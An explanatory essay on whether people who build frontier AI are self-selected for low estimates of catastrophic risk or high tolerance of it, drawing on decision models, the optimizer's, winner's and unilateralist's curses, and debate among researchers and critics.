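# Self-Selection of Risk-Tolerant Optimists into Frontier AI Development

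## The claim that AI builders are a self-selected group

In September 2026, millions of people learned that many builders of the most capable AI systems think the systems might kill everyone but keep building them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that one Anthropic researcher's resignation post had over 110 million views. In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked why people who believe this keep building the systems.

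A group is self-selected when it differs from the wider population because its members chose to join it. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build tend not to build it, so those who do may be unusually optimistic about the danger or unusually willing to accept it. Self-selection could explain their attitudes even if they are sincere and held the same views before taking the job.

### What the words and numbers mean

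A frontier AI company, or lab, trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Most of the worry is about what these companies may build next: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities.

Catastrophe here means human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human control. This includes a future in which people survive but never again have a say in what happens. A 2024 survey of AI researchers used much the same definition, asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, 2026).

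A risk estimate, known in the field as "p(doom)", is the probability a person assigns to catastrophe from AI. Public estimates often sound comparable when they aren't. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which might include a disaster that humanity recovers from. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was asked about the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." These two answers don't show which man is more worried.

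These risk estimates are also rough. Axios explains that inside a lab, "10 percent" can mean that people are extremely uncertain about something unprecedented, whereas an airline passenger would take it as a reason to leave the plane. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a passage reproduced by the forum user williamkiely, Hassabis explains that the point was to say the risk is real, and adds, "We have no idea what the percentage chance is." Bridge engineers, by contrast, aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years, and they use calculation and measurement to meet that target.

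That comparison comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with anything like present methods. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their book, they also question the numbers themselves. What people say in public can differ from what they tell themselves and from what they actually expect, and they suspect that some executives who quote double-digit odds have never really pictured the event.

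A person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, even if sincere and precise, doesn't show whether they would build AI. That also depends on their risk tolerance, the highest probability of catastrophe at which they would still go ahead. For example, someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and would accept 25 percent would build it, while someone who puts the risk at 3 percent but would accept only 1 percent would refuse.

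### The argument in four premises

1. People differ in their risk estimates and in their risk tolerance.
2. These differences affect who founds a frontier AI company, who joins one and who declines to.
3. Entrants, meaning the people who do found or join, are therefore more optimistic or more risk-tolerant than equally informed people who stay out.
4. Entrants decide what to build.

People draw two conclusions from this:

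- Outsiders should discount the reassurances that builders give.
- Dangerous AI may come into being even if most informed people would refuse to build it.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since even people who know the arguments equally well disagree about building advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped to make superintelligence a serious subject. In a recent paper on when to build it, he responds to Yudkowsky and Soares by reversing their slogan. He writes that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since people die anyway and advanced AI might change that. The mathematician Olle Häggström has followed the same debate for years. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58 and wonders about his chances of reaching 65, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent under present circumstances. More reading may not settle the disagreement, because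 much of it is about how to weigh a gamble.

There is at least testimony for the second premise. Commenting on Vojta Kovarik's essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee who writes as leogao reports that many people who take extinction risk seriously refuse to join the company, and that those who care a lot often leave, largely from stress. Self-selection therefore continues after hiring. But leogao adds that for most employees the job is just a job, and they hold no strong beliefs about where the technology is going. If the worried stay away or leave, many of those who remain may never have estimated the risk, and they would act much as risk-tolerant people do without having decided to accept it.

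The third premise could fail even if the first two hold. Some people join AI companies because they fear the technology and hope to make it safer. If enough of them do, entrants as a group could be as worried as people outside, or more so. The comparison must also be with "equally informed" outsiders, because a machine learning engineer who is less worried than a random member of the public may simply know more, and that difference would not be evidence of selection.

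The fourth premise is true of some entrants much more than others. Founders and executives have far more say over a company's direction than a newly hired engineer does, so the beliefs of a few leaders may matter more than the average belief among staff. Governments and investors can overrule all of them, but have mostly let the companies proceed so far.

### Why the two conclusions need separate support

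Self-selection is a reason to discount AI builders' reassurances only if it favors people with lower estimates of the risk. If builders see the danger as clearly as everyone else and merely tolerate more of it, outsiders have no reason to adjust the builders' risk estimates, and it would be sensible to accept those estimates but object to the builders taking the risk.

Discounting AI builders' optimism also makes sense only if it comes from something other than knowledge. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, an early AI Impacts analysis of why AI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than others do, treats a person's view as the product of what they know about AI and other things, such as a hopeful temperament. If hopeful people are more likely to enter the field, its experts will be more optimistic than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would be, and that difference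 is bias. The analysis acknowledges that expertise is hard to rule out as the explanation, and that wishful thinking could produce the same pattern without selection. It adds that a field full of optimists skews the overall picture only once its members make most of the predictions, as they do in AI.

If it is right to discount what AI builders say because their field attracts optimists, the discount applies only to their reassurances. A warning from a builder should count for more than the same warning from an outsider, unless the builder joined the field because they were already worried about AI.

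A few people could build what most would refuse to build, either because they tolerate more risk or because they estimate the risk to be lower. They need not be wrong about the odds. But there must be enough willing and capable people to do the work without the others, and no outside authority must stop them. Establishing that most people who understand the question would refuse also requires evidence from outside the labs, which a survey of lab employees could not provide.

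### Selection, socialization and deception

In the bluntest version of the argument, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the people who understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies" and that those who did had found some way to convince themselves that things would be fine. They note that some people already worried in 2015 that aligning a superintelligence (giving it goals compatible with human survival) might be as hard as launching a rocket, and that none of those people founded OpenAI. They think founders of bold start-ups generally overestimate their chances, because people who do so are the ones who found start-ups. In their view, AI does not attract especially reckless leaders, but it differs from other fields in what happens when founders are wrong.

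Amodei is a founder who is difficult to square with this claim. According to Alexander, he was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in tech. He had heard the arguments from Yudkowsky himself and took them seriously. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that he must have persuaded himself later that it would be all right. But if founding a company proves that the founder did not genuinely understand the danger, no founder could ever count against the claim. The four premises are more modest and therefore easier to test. They concern averages, and they allow for a founder who fears the technology and accepts the risk.

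Yudkowsky and Soares, too, rely only partly on selection. Much of their account describes socialization, meaning changes in belief after entry, through training, colleagues or the work itself. They compare AI researchers, who casually exchange p(doom) estimates at work, with anaesthetists in the mid-twentieth century, whose patients died at more than a hundred times the later rate. The death rate stayed at that level for over two decades, even though the profession had studied the problem extensively. Anaesthetists had apparently grown used to a figure that looked good compared with the rest of medicine, an explanation that doesn't depend on who entered the profession.

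A company could change its collective judgment by hiring different people if selection mostly explains its employees' views, but not if socialization does, because the new people would soon adopt their colleagues' views. Telling the two apart requires a record of what someone thought before they joined. Matthew Barnett, a founder of the AI company Mechanize who openly argues for speeding up AI, points to such a record. He says he had been arguing publicly against AI risk claims since at least 2023 and had no intention of starting a company until very shortly before he did. That order of events fits selection. But he also thinks friends and colleagues sway people's views far more than money does. If he is right, socialization could still explain much of what other builders believe, and perhaps some of what he believed before he founded anything.

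A third possibility, and the popular one in 2026, is deliberate deception. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, presents the doom story as one that the AI industry itself has imposed. Alexander lists the motives that cynics suggest: to make the product sound powerful, to draw attention away from present harms, or to win rules that shut out smaller competitors. In this theory, builders exaggerate a danger they privately think is small, whereas in the selection argument they sincerely underrate or accept it.

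The evidence suggests that AI company leaders' warnings are sincere. Alexander's best evidence is that they gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke makes a similar point about the wider movement, which described its fears in detail for about two decades while they still sounded like science fiction. But people who sincerely warn of a risk may still understate its probability. Yudkowsky and Soares think people often say "20 percent" when they cannot deny a risk and do not want to worry anyone.

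Alexander also argues that experts with no company ties are just as concerned as those inside, which is evidence against the selection hypothesis as well as the cynics' view. If that is literally true, entrants do not have lower risk estimates than informed outsiders, and only the part of the third premise about risk tolerance can still hold. But the survey he cites reached mostly academics, so it mainly measures concern among outsiders and can't establish how they compare with insiders.

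Kovarik's essay explains how a company could end up reckless. For a firm that cares only about money, bankruptcy and the end of the world are equally bad, so its financial interest favours a gamble that almost every employee might reject. Kovarik lists the selective hiring of "people with biased beliefs" among the ways the firm could take that gamble anyway, and thinks such habits mostly develop without anyone planning them. A comment under the essay suggests that the bias might operate through something as vague as "culture fit". The comments also include a warning that applies to the whole subject, which is that whenever a study finds no bias, someone can claim that the real mechanism is more indirect.

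### The view that this is ordinary disagreement

Barnett also does not see himself as the product of a faulty selection process. He considers human extinction from AI a credible but small risk, and he denies that it would mean the loss of everything valuable, since the AIs would be part of the world too. He compares the choice to develop AI with the move from foraging to farming. People lost a way of life, but he is glad they made the change, and he is "happy to take that trade". By the definitions above, he has a low risk estimate and a high risk tolerance, and he reached both by argument.

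A commenter under Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025) argued that people who press ahead with AI development think extinction is less likely or give more weight to the benefits, which the commenter called "a rather ordinary disagreement over facts and values". On this view, developers' private interests are close to the public interest, because they would die in the catastrophe along with everyone else.

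This description supports most of the argument, because lower probabilities and greater weight on the benefits are the two traits that the third premise attributes to entrants. The dispute is over whether anything has gone wrong. The appeal to self-interest is weaker than it seems. Developers use their own estimates to judge the risk to their own lives, so those who underrate a danger will also underrate it for themselves.

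As a test, the commenter suggested that if the labs privately wanted everyone to slow down and felt trapped by competition, they would lobby for a collective slowdown. The commenter knew of no such lobbying. Thompson reports that by September 2026, Amodei had repeatedly urged a global pause, Sam Altman of OpenAI had voiced support for slowing the pace, and more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter warning that AI development could outrun human control. Signing takes little effort, and Thompson notes that most of the signatories then went back to work. Still, it is now harder to maintain that the builders are all content with the bet.

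### People who warn are self-selected too

People who find the case for AI catastrophe silly usually work on something else rather than spend years refuting it. The people who know the arguments best are therefore largely those who found them convincing early on, and nobody may ever have worked full-time on the strongest case for calm. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares this kind of expertise with the philosophy of religion, where most specialists believe in God but nobody takes that as evidence that most philosophers do. The commenter was criticizing a survey of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who work on long-term AI. Some people in such a sample may have been selected twice, because they cared enough about the danger to study it and were comfortable enough with it to take the job.

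This weakens the case for discounting builders' reassurances, or at least for discounting them alone. An outsider who discounts the labs' optimism should also discount their critics' pessimism, though not necessarily by the same amount. There is also no obvious neutral party to consult, because the people with no stake in either camp are mostly those who have thought least about the issue.

Skewed beliefs among critics do less to weaken the worry that a willing few will build what most would refuse, because a critic's mistake does not create an AI system. Critics could cause the reverse problem if they had the power to stop one, since, as the commenter under Sharpe's essay points out, a veto can block a project that would have done good. Axios reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, so critics are already seeking that kind of power.

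## Low risk estimates, high risk tolerance and the belief that joining helps

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to found a frontier AI company and feels responsible for everything that follows. If they stay out, the project doesn't happen. If they go ahead, they expect it to end in catastrophe with probability p, their own risk estimate, and to turn out well otherwise. Let B be the value they put on the good outcome and L the loss from a catastrophe. They also gain private rewards w (money, status, interesting work) and give up their next-best career, worth o. Entry pays if

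(1 − p)B − pL + w ≥ o

Moving the terms in p to one side gives B + w − o ≥ p(B + L), so the researcher enters as long as p is no higher than

p* = (B + w − o) / (B + L)

This threshold is the researcher's risk tolerance. It depends on what they value and what else they could do, not on their risk estimate.

Suppose the private rewards only match those of the next-best career, so that w and o cancel. A founder who thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good has a threshold of 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. One who thinks it would be two and a third times as bad has a threshold of 30 percent. Pay hardly matters to someone who thinks the stakes are very large. If B and L together are worth 1,000 times the job's advantage over the next-best career, that advantage raises the threshold by a tenth of a percentage point.

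### Where a high tolerance comes from

Reasonable people who agree on the facts can still have very different risk thresholds. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how different, using the one-off risk of extinction a society should accept for AI that raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. In his model, society should accept any risk below 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is the value of life without the AI and U₁ is its value with the AI if everyone survives. This is the founder's threshold with B as the gain (U₁ − U₀), L as everything people already have (U₀), and private rewards left out.

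The cutoff depends heavily on γ, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When γ is close to 1, each doubling of income adds about as much welfare as the last. When γ is 2 or above, welfare approaches a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would add little to the welfare of someone who is comfortable today.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
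|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

In the first column, the chance of extinction that people would accept for the same technology ranges from 1.9 to 35 percent, depending on their tastes. The middle column assumes that AI also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Even cautious people would then accept a risk of more than one in four, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does. Bostrom relies on the same consideration when he points out that people die anyway if nobody builds superintelligence.

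A high risk tolerance can therefore come from believing that AI will greatly extend life, rather than from a reckless temperament. That belief is a prediction and could be wrong. In this model, optimism about AI's benefits counts as risk tolerance, even when the entrant is not optimistic about the danger.

Jones did not mean these figures as advice. His model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people. He notes that many people would disagree and would therefore have lower cutoffs. He also points out that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people, since they have more to lose and less to gain. By that reasoning, wealthy founders should be more cautious than most people, so something else must explain their willingness to build.

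### The same choice for opposite reasons

A founder who puts the risk at 3 percent and would accept 5 might start a company, and so might one who puts it at 25 percent and would accept 30. Nobody could tell from that decision alone which of them thinks the risk is low.

Economists face this problem whenever they infer people's preferences from their choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, illustrates it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as evidence that people like fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences (selfish or fair-minded) with three beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer half, but two of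 those four are selfish and do so because they expect a lower offer to be rejected.

Manski's second example is about students choosing whether to stay in education. He shows that a researcher who misjudges what students expect to earn can conclude that they don't care about earnings. People who judge AI builders can make the same mistake. A critic who puts the risk at 30 percent, and assumes that any informed person must agree, will think a founder who believes it is 3 percent is callous. The opposite mistake is to assume that founders are as cautious as everyone else and so must know something reassuring.

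Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities directly. This helps only if everyone knows which probability they are discussing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, wrote that he might accept up to a 2 percent chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this his "Faust parameter". He recounts in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that some readers mistook it for his estimate of the danger from AI, and one asked why it was so low.

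Aaronson then put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 percent as well. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favored going ahead "with extreme caution". Taken at face value, his estimate equals his threshold, although the prize in his Faustian bargain was knowledge, and he might value the prize from AI more or less. He also wrote that he didn't yet know whose side he would be on in a losing war against a superior alien mind. In the model, that is a doubt about L, the size of the loss, and it would raise his tolerance for risk without changing his estimate.

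### Two hundred candidates

The two traits have different effects on a group. Imagine 200 people who can all build advanced AI and all feel responsible for the result. They fall into four groups of fifty, which put the risk at 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent. In each group, half would accept a risk of up to 10 percent and half up to 30 percent. Everyone whose estimate is within their tolerance enters.

| Risk estimate | Candidates | Entrants who tolerate 10% | Entrants who tolerate 30% |
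|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 50 | 75 |

The 125 entrants put the risk at 6.4 percent on average, compared with 19 percent for all 200 candidates and 40 percent for the 75 who stay out. The entrants are also more tolerant of risk, with 60 percent willing to accept the higher risk, compared with 50 percent of all candidates. These differences arise without anyone changing their mind or misleading anyone.

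Selection also creates a link between the two traits, which are unrelated among the candidates. Every entrant who puts the risk at 20 percent is highly tolerant, because less tolerant people with that estimate stayed out. The average estimate is 8.7 percent among entrants who tolerate a 30 percent risk and 3 percent among those who tolerate only 10 percent. The people inside a company who are most worried about the risk would then tend to be the ones willing to accept the most risk.

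A founder's high risk estimate is therefore better evidence about their risk tolerance than a low one. A founder who feels responsible for the whole project and puts the risk at 20 percent must be willing to accept that much risk. If the same founder put it at 1 percent, the most they would accept could be 2 percent or 60 percent.

In this example, selection lowers the average estimate much more than it raises the average tolerance, but only because the candidates disagree far more about the size of the risk than about how much risk to accept. The result changes if the two sets of numbers are swapped, so that four groups of fifty people tolerate risks of 1, 5, 20 and 50 percent respectively, and half of each group estimates the risk at 10 percent and half at 30 percent. Now 75 people enter. Their average estimate is 16.7 percent, close to the 20 percent average for all candidates, but their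 average tolerance is 40 percent, about twice that of all candidates. A survey that asked these entrants only for their risk estimates would show little difference from the candidates as a whole.

The example also assumes that estimates and tolerance are unrelated among the candidates, but someone excited about AI might both play down the danger and accept more of it. Suppose the 100 candidates with the lowest estimates all tolerate 30 percent and the other 100 all tolerate 10 percent. Only the first 100 enter, so all the entrants are highly tolerant, and their average estimate is 3 percent.

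### One employee among thousands

Few people who join a frontier AI company are in the founder's position. The project will go ahead whether they join or not, so a new employee has reason to ask how much their own work changes the odds. Let d be the believed marginal effect, meaning the amount by which they think their joining raises the probability of catastrophe. If they stay out, they expect (1 − p)B − pL + o. If they join, they expect (1 − p − d)B − (p + d)L + w. Subtracting the first from the second shows that joining pays if

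w − o − d(B + L) ≥ 0

The risk estimate p has dropped out, so an engineer who puts the risk at 50 percent and one who puts it at 1 percent will make the same choice if they agree about everything else. If d is close to zero, the choice depends on pay and interest in the work.

How close to zero d must be depends on how much the person has at stake. Take an engineer who thinks that joining adds one chance in a million of catastrophe. If the difference between the good and bad outcomes matters to them 1,000 times as much as the advantage of the job, the expected harm is a thousandth of that advantage. But someone who counts the lives of billions of strangers might put the difference at a billion times the advantage of the job, and the expected harm would then be 1,000 times the advantage. A company could therefore lose the people who care most about strangers even if it hires without regard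 to anyone's risk estimate. That would fit the OpenAI employee's remark under Kovarik's essay that people who care a lot often leave.

There is experimental evidence that people accept more harm when they feel their own choice makes less difference. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, gave 252 people, mostly students, a choice between ten euros and the life of a mouse. Of those who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money. Others decided in groups of eight, where each person still chose privately whether to take ten euros, but eight mice would die if anyone in the group did. In the groups, 58.6 percent took the money, and every mouse died. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been killed, as the participants learned afterwards.)

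In Falk and colleagues' model, someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that their refusal would save the mice will take the money unless the deaths matter to them more than ten times as much as the ten euros. In the employee's formula, too, a large harm can count for little if the chance of making a difference is small enough. As the model predicts, people who thought their choice was less likely to matter took the money more often. The researchers asked about this belief just after the choice, so some answers may have been excuses. But in a second experiment, about donations to a children's cancer charity, spectators with nothing to excuse gave similar answers.

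The difference between deciding alone and in a group was not large, and it would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if groups had no effect. The charity experiment found the same pattern, though, and its participants became more selfish in the group setting with repetition. A possible reason comes from the first experiment, where half the participants put the chance that all seven others would refuse at roughly 10 percent or more. Given how often people actually took the money, the chance was about 0.2 percent. People may begin a job with an inflated sense of how much their choice matters and lose it with experience.

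Some participants refused the money whatever they expected the others to do. The researchers estimate that about one in seven people reason this way. If such people also refuse to work on a project they consider wrong, even when someone else would take their place, AI companies will employ fewer of them. Staff at those companies would be unusually inclined to judge a job by the difference they make by taking it, whatever they think of the risk.

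The belief that one employee makes no difference is also open to dispute. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, finds the argument that someone else would do the job anyway weak. A job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, so hiring the applicant does more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the companies are short of talented people, so an extra employee increases the amount of work done. The organization thinks most jobs at these companies mainly speed up progress toward dangerous systems, and that d is positive for nearly all of them.

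### When fear is a reason to join

The exceptions are jobs such as safety research, information security and the design of company safeguards. Someone who expects such work to lower the risk has a negative d, so the term −d(B + L) favors joining. The greater the loss they fear, the more it favors joining.

A higher risk estimate can also strengthen the case for joining. Suppose a safety researcher expects their work to remove one ten-thousandth of the total risk. They would expect to lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points if they estimate it at 50 percent, but by only 0.0001 points if they estimate it at 1 percent. A researcher with the higher estimate therefore has fifty times as strong a reason to take the job, which is the reverse of the founder's case.

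Joe Carlsmith reasoned this way when he moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. He had spent about seven years at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, mostly studying risks from AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he writes that he tentatively thinks the company does more good than harm, but he doesn't regard that as decisive, because a person can do good inside an organization that does harm. He also says he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at the company. Under the founder's model, Holden Karnofsky, who also works there, would not have entered either. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he gave roughly even odds of things going well if humanity stays as reckless as it is now, and nobody with a 50 percent risk estimate enters in the 200-candidate example.

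Beliefs about d can be as mistaken as beliefs about p. According to 80,000 Hours, experts disagree about which alignment research has reduced the risk at all. Training models with human feedback made them easier to control, but it also made them more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. Two equally informed people could disagree about whether d is above or below zero for the same job, and the one who thinks it is below zero is more likely to apply. As a result, staff may overestimate their own influence on AI even if their view of AI itself is realistic.

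### Why responsibility matters

A higher risk estimate can keep someone out in the founder's model, but in the employee's model it can do so only by changing d. Selection for low estimates and high tolerance should therefore be strongest among people who feel responsible for the whole outcome. Founders and chief executives should differ most in their views from comparable people who stayed out, followed by the first few employees, whose work could decide whether the company survives. Engineers who join a company that already has thousands of staff should resemble engineers elsewhere, except in what they want to earn and work on.

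This depends on how responsible people feel, and even a founder can feel replaceable. A founder who says "If we don't build it, a rival will" is applying the employee's reasoning to a company. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) analyzes how this reasoning affects a race between two developers. Each compares deploying first with letting the other deploy first. A catastrophe would ruin both developers whoever caused it, so the loss appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, just as p cancels for the employee. The timing then depends only on the reward for winning.

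Tan calls the resulting conditions a "suicide region", in which both developers rush to deploy even though they expect a net loss after accounting for the risk. The region grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse, because a worse catastrophe makes rushing less worthwhile but gives neither developer a reason to wait.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that each developer expects the other to go ahead just as dangerously. Tan contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the developers choose before the race starts. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. The difference suggests that founders who start a race should be more strongly selected for their views of risk than founders who join one already under way.

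A company that accepts extra risk because its rivals are already dangerous may still be adding to the danger. If five companies each accept three extra percentage points of risk for this reason, together they add fifteen, which perhaps none of them would have accepted alone.

### Telling the channels apart

People may join frontier AI development because they think the risk is low, because they accept a high risk, because they think their joining makes no difference, or because they think their joining helps. People with different reasons can be expected to respond differently to bad news.

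| Reason for entering | Likely risk estimate | If the danger turns out to be greater | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is low | Low | Leaves once the estimate passes their tolerance | Better information about the risk |
| The gamble is worth it | Low or high | Stays until a higher threshold | An outside limit, or doubts about the benefits |
| Joining makes no difference | Any | Stays | A better job, or a greater sense of responsibility |
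| Joining reduces the risk | Often high | Has more reason to stay | Evidence that the work doesn't help |

Asking people for their probabilities is the most direct test, but a question about the danger alone would only identify low risk estimates. An interviewer would also need to ask what risk the person would accept if the choice were theirs alone, and how they think their own work changes the odds. For people who can't honestly give a single figure, Manski suggests asking for a range. The answers would depend on candor, and someone who has already taken the job has a motive to justify it.

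Behavior after alarming news is harder to fake but also harder to interpret. People who resign when the evidence gets worse were probably paying attention to the risk, but those who stay might tolerate a lot of risk, feel replaceable, hope to help or not believe the evidence. In Tan's model, even a serious accident short of extinction would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. A company's decision to carry on after such a warning therefore doesn't prove that its leaders think the danger is small.

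The remedies also differ. Suppose that conclusive research puts the risk at 19 percent and all 200 candidates accept the figure. The 50 entrants who tolerate only 10 percent drop out. But 25 highly tolerant people join, having stayed out before because they put the risk at 50 percent, so the number of entrants falls only from 125 to 100. Suppose instead that a law forbids anyone to go ahead at a risk above 10 percent but leaves the estimate to the builders. That removes the 25 of the original 125 entrants who put the risk at 20 percent, while the other 100 believe they comply. To stop all 200, an outside body would have to apply the 10 percent limit using its own estimate of 19 percent.

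Making builders pay for disasters has a similar weakness. Tan shows that a large enough liability closes the suicide region, as does forcing the winner to share enough of the prize. In the founder's model, a liability adds to L and lowers the threshold. A liability about seven times the value of success would lower a founder's threshold from 30 percent to 10 percent. But founders weigh any penalty by their own estimate of how likely they are to incur it. If the same founder put the risk at 1 percent, the liability would have to be about 97 times the value of success to stop them. And no one could collect it after human extinction. Tan replies that small and large disasters would have the same underlying cause, so a developer who fears paying for the small ones has a reason to guard against both.

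If insurance were compulsory, founders would have to pay for risk before anything goes wrong, and the premium would depend on the insurer's estimate of that risk instead of their own. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues for such a requirement partly because technology founders are known for optimism, overconfidence and a high tolerance for risk, which lead people to buy too little insurance voluntarily. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would presumably gain from the rule. He estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, so premiums could make founders pay for the risk of a large industrial accident but not for the risk of human extinction.

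## How selection turns honest disagreement into systematic error

In the example with 200 candidates, the entrants put the risk far lower than the people who stayed out, but that doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Concluding that the entrants are wrong requires an assumption about why people disagree, usually that everyone makes honest errors and is as likely to estimate too high as too low.

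Suppose the true risk is 20 percent. A third of the candidates estimate it at 10 percent, a third at 20 and a third at 30, and all would accept a risk of up to 15 percent. Their average estimate is right, but only those who estimated 10 percent go ahead, so every entrant thinks the risk is half its true level.

### Choosing the option that looks best

One person choosing among several options has the same problem. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The optimizer's curse* that people who take their estimates at face value and pick the best-looking option should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are unbiased. The online article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their example of three options that are all actually worth zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1. On average, the highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high, because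 the option that looks best is usually one the chooser has overrated.

In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen applied this idea to a model in which people reason perfectly but have different priors, meaning the beliefs they held before seeing any evidence. Each person picks the action they think most likely to succeed, so they are more likely to pick an action whose chances they overestimated than one whose chances they underestimated.

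Suppose someone has two possible projects, each with a true 50 percent chance of success. For each project, they are equally likely to believe that the chance is 40 percent or 60 percent. Three times out of four, at least one project looks like a 60 percent chance, and they choose it. Their average belief about the chosen project is 55 percent. With four projects, it is almost 59 percent. Talented people with many career options therefore have more room for this kind of mistake than people with few.

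Van den Steen derives several other biases from the same mechanism. If everyone picks the approach that looks best to them, many will think their rivals picked worse ones and expect to outperform them. Someone who overrated their approach will also tend to blame outside events if it fails and credit their own choice if it succeeds.

This error can arise without wishful thinking or a financial stake. In four studies, *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* found that students and managers behaved as if they were unaware that they were more likely to choose an option if they overestimated it, which left them too optimistic about what they chose. On this theory, the overestimate exists before the choice, so the fact that Matthew Barnett held his views on AI risk before he founded Mechanize is no evidence that they are accurate.

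### The winner's curse

In an auction, many people estimate the value of the same item, and whoever values it most gets it. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson had M.B.A. students in twelve Boston University classes bid on jars of coins or paper clips, each jar worth $8. Futility Closet's *The Winner's Curse* (2015) reports that the students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost $2.01 on average.

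The students as a group underestimated the value of the jars, but the winners still overpaid. By the same logic, the people who build AI could underestimate its danger even if most experts overestimate it.

Bazerman and Samuelson explain in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* that bidders usually offer somewhat less than they think the item is worth. The winner loses money when their overestimate is larger than that discount. This is more likely when there are more rivals, because the highest of many estimates tends to be further from the truth than the highest of a few. Thaler (1988) notes in *Anomalies* that this winner's curse cannot occur if all bidders are rational, because they would allow for it. Thaler also repeats an earlier observation that a bidder who wins a tract of land against two or three others may feel fine, but one who wins against fifty should feel "Ill."

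### The unilateralist's curse

Bidders want to make a profit. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that people who care only about the common good can make the same mistake. Their model works as follows:

1. An initiative has a true value V*, which nobody knows. V* is negative if the initiative does more harm than good.
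2. Each of N people estimates the value as V* + d, where d is a random error that is independent of everyone else's.
3. Each person goes ahead if their own estimate is above zero.
4. The initiative happens if at least one person goes ahead, whatever the others think.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. One person mistakenly approves a harmful initiative with probability 1 − F(−V*). All N people decline with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, so the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

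P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the judgment errors are normally distributed and the initiative is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors, so V* is −1. Each judge then declines with probability 0.84.

| Number of judges | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.97 |

A harmful initiative that any single judge would probably reject is likely to go ahead if five judges can each launch it. The judges who approve it estimate its value, on average, at about half a standard deviation above zero. Its true value is about one standard deviation below zero, so they overestimate it by about one and a half.

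The effect weakens as the initiative's harm grows relative to how much people disagree. If the harm equals two standard deviations of the judges' estimates instead of one, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead falls from 58 to 11 percent. Predictions about AI range from Barnett's small risk to the near-certain extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. If much of that spread is error, even a very harmful project could find a sincere supporter.

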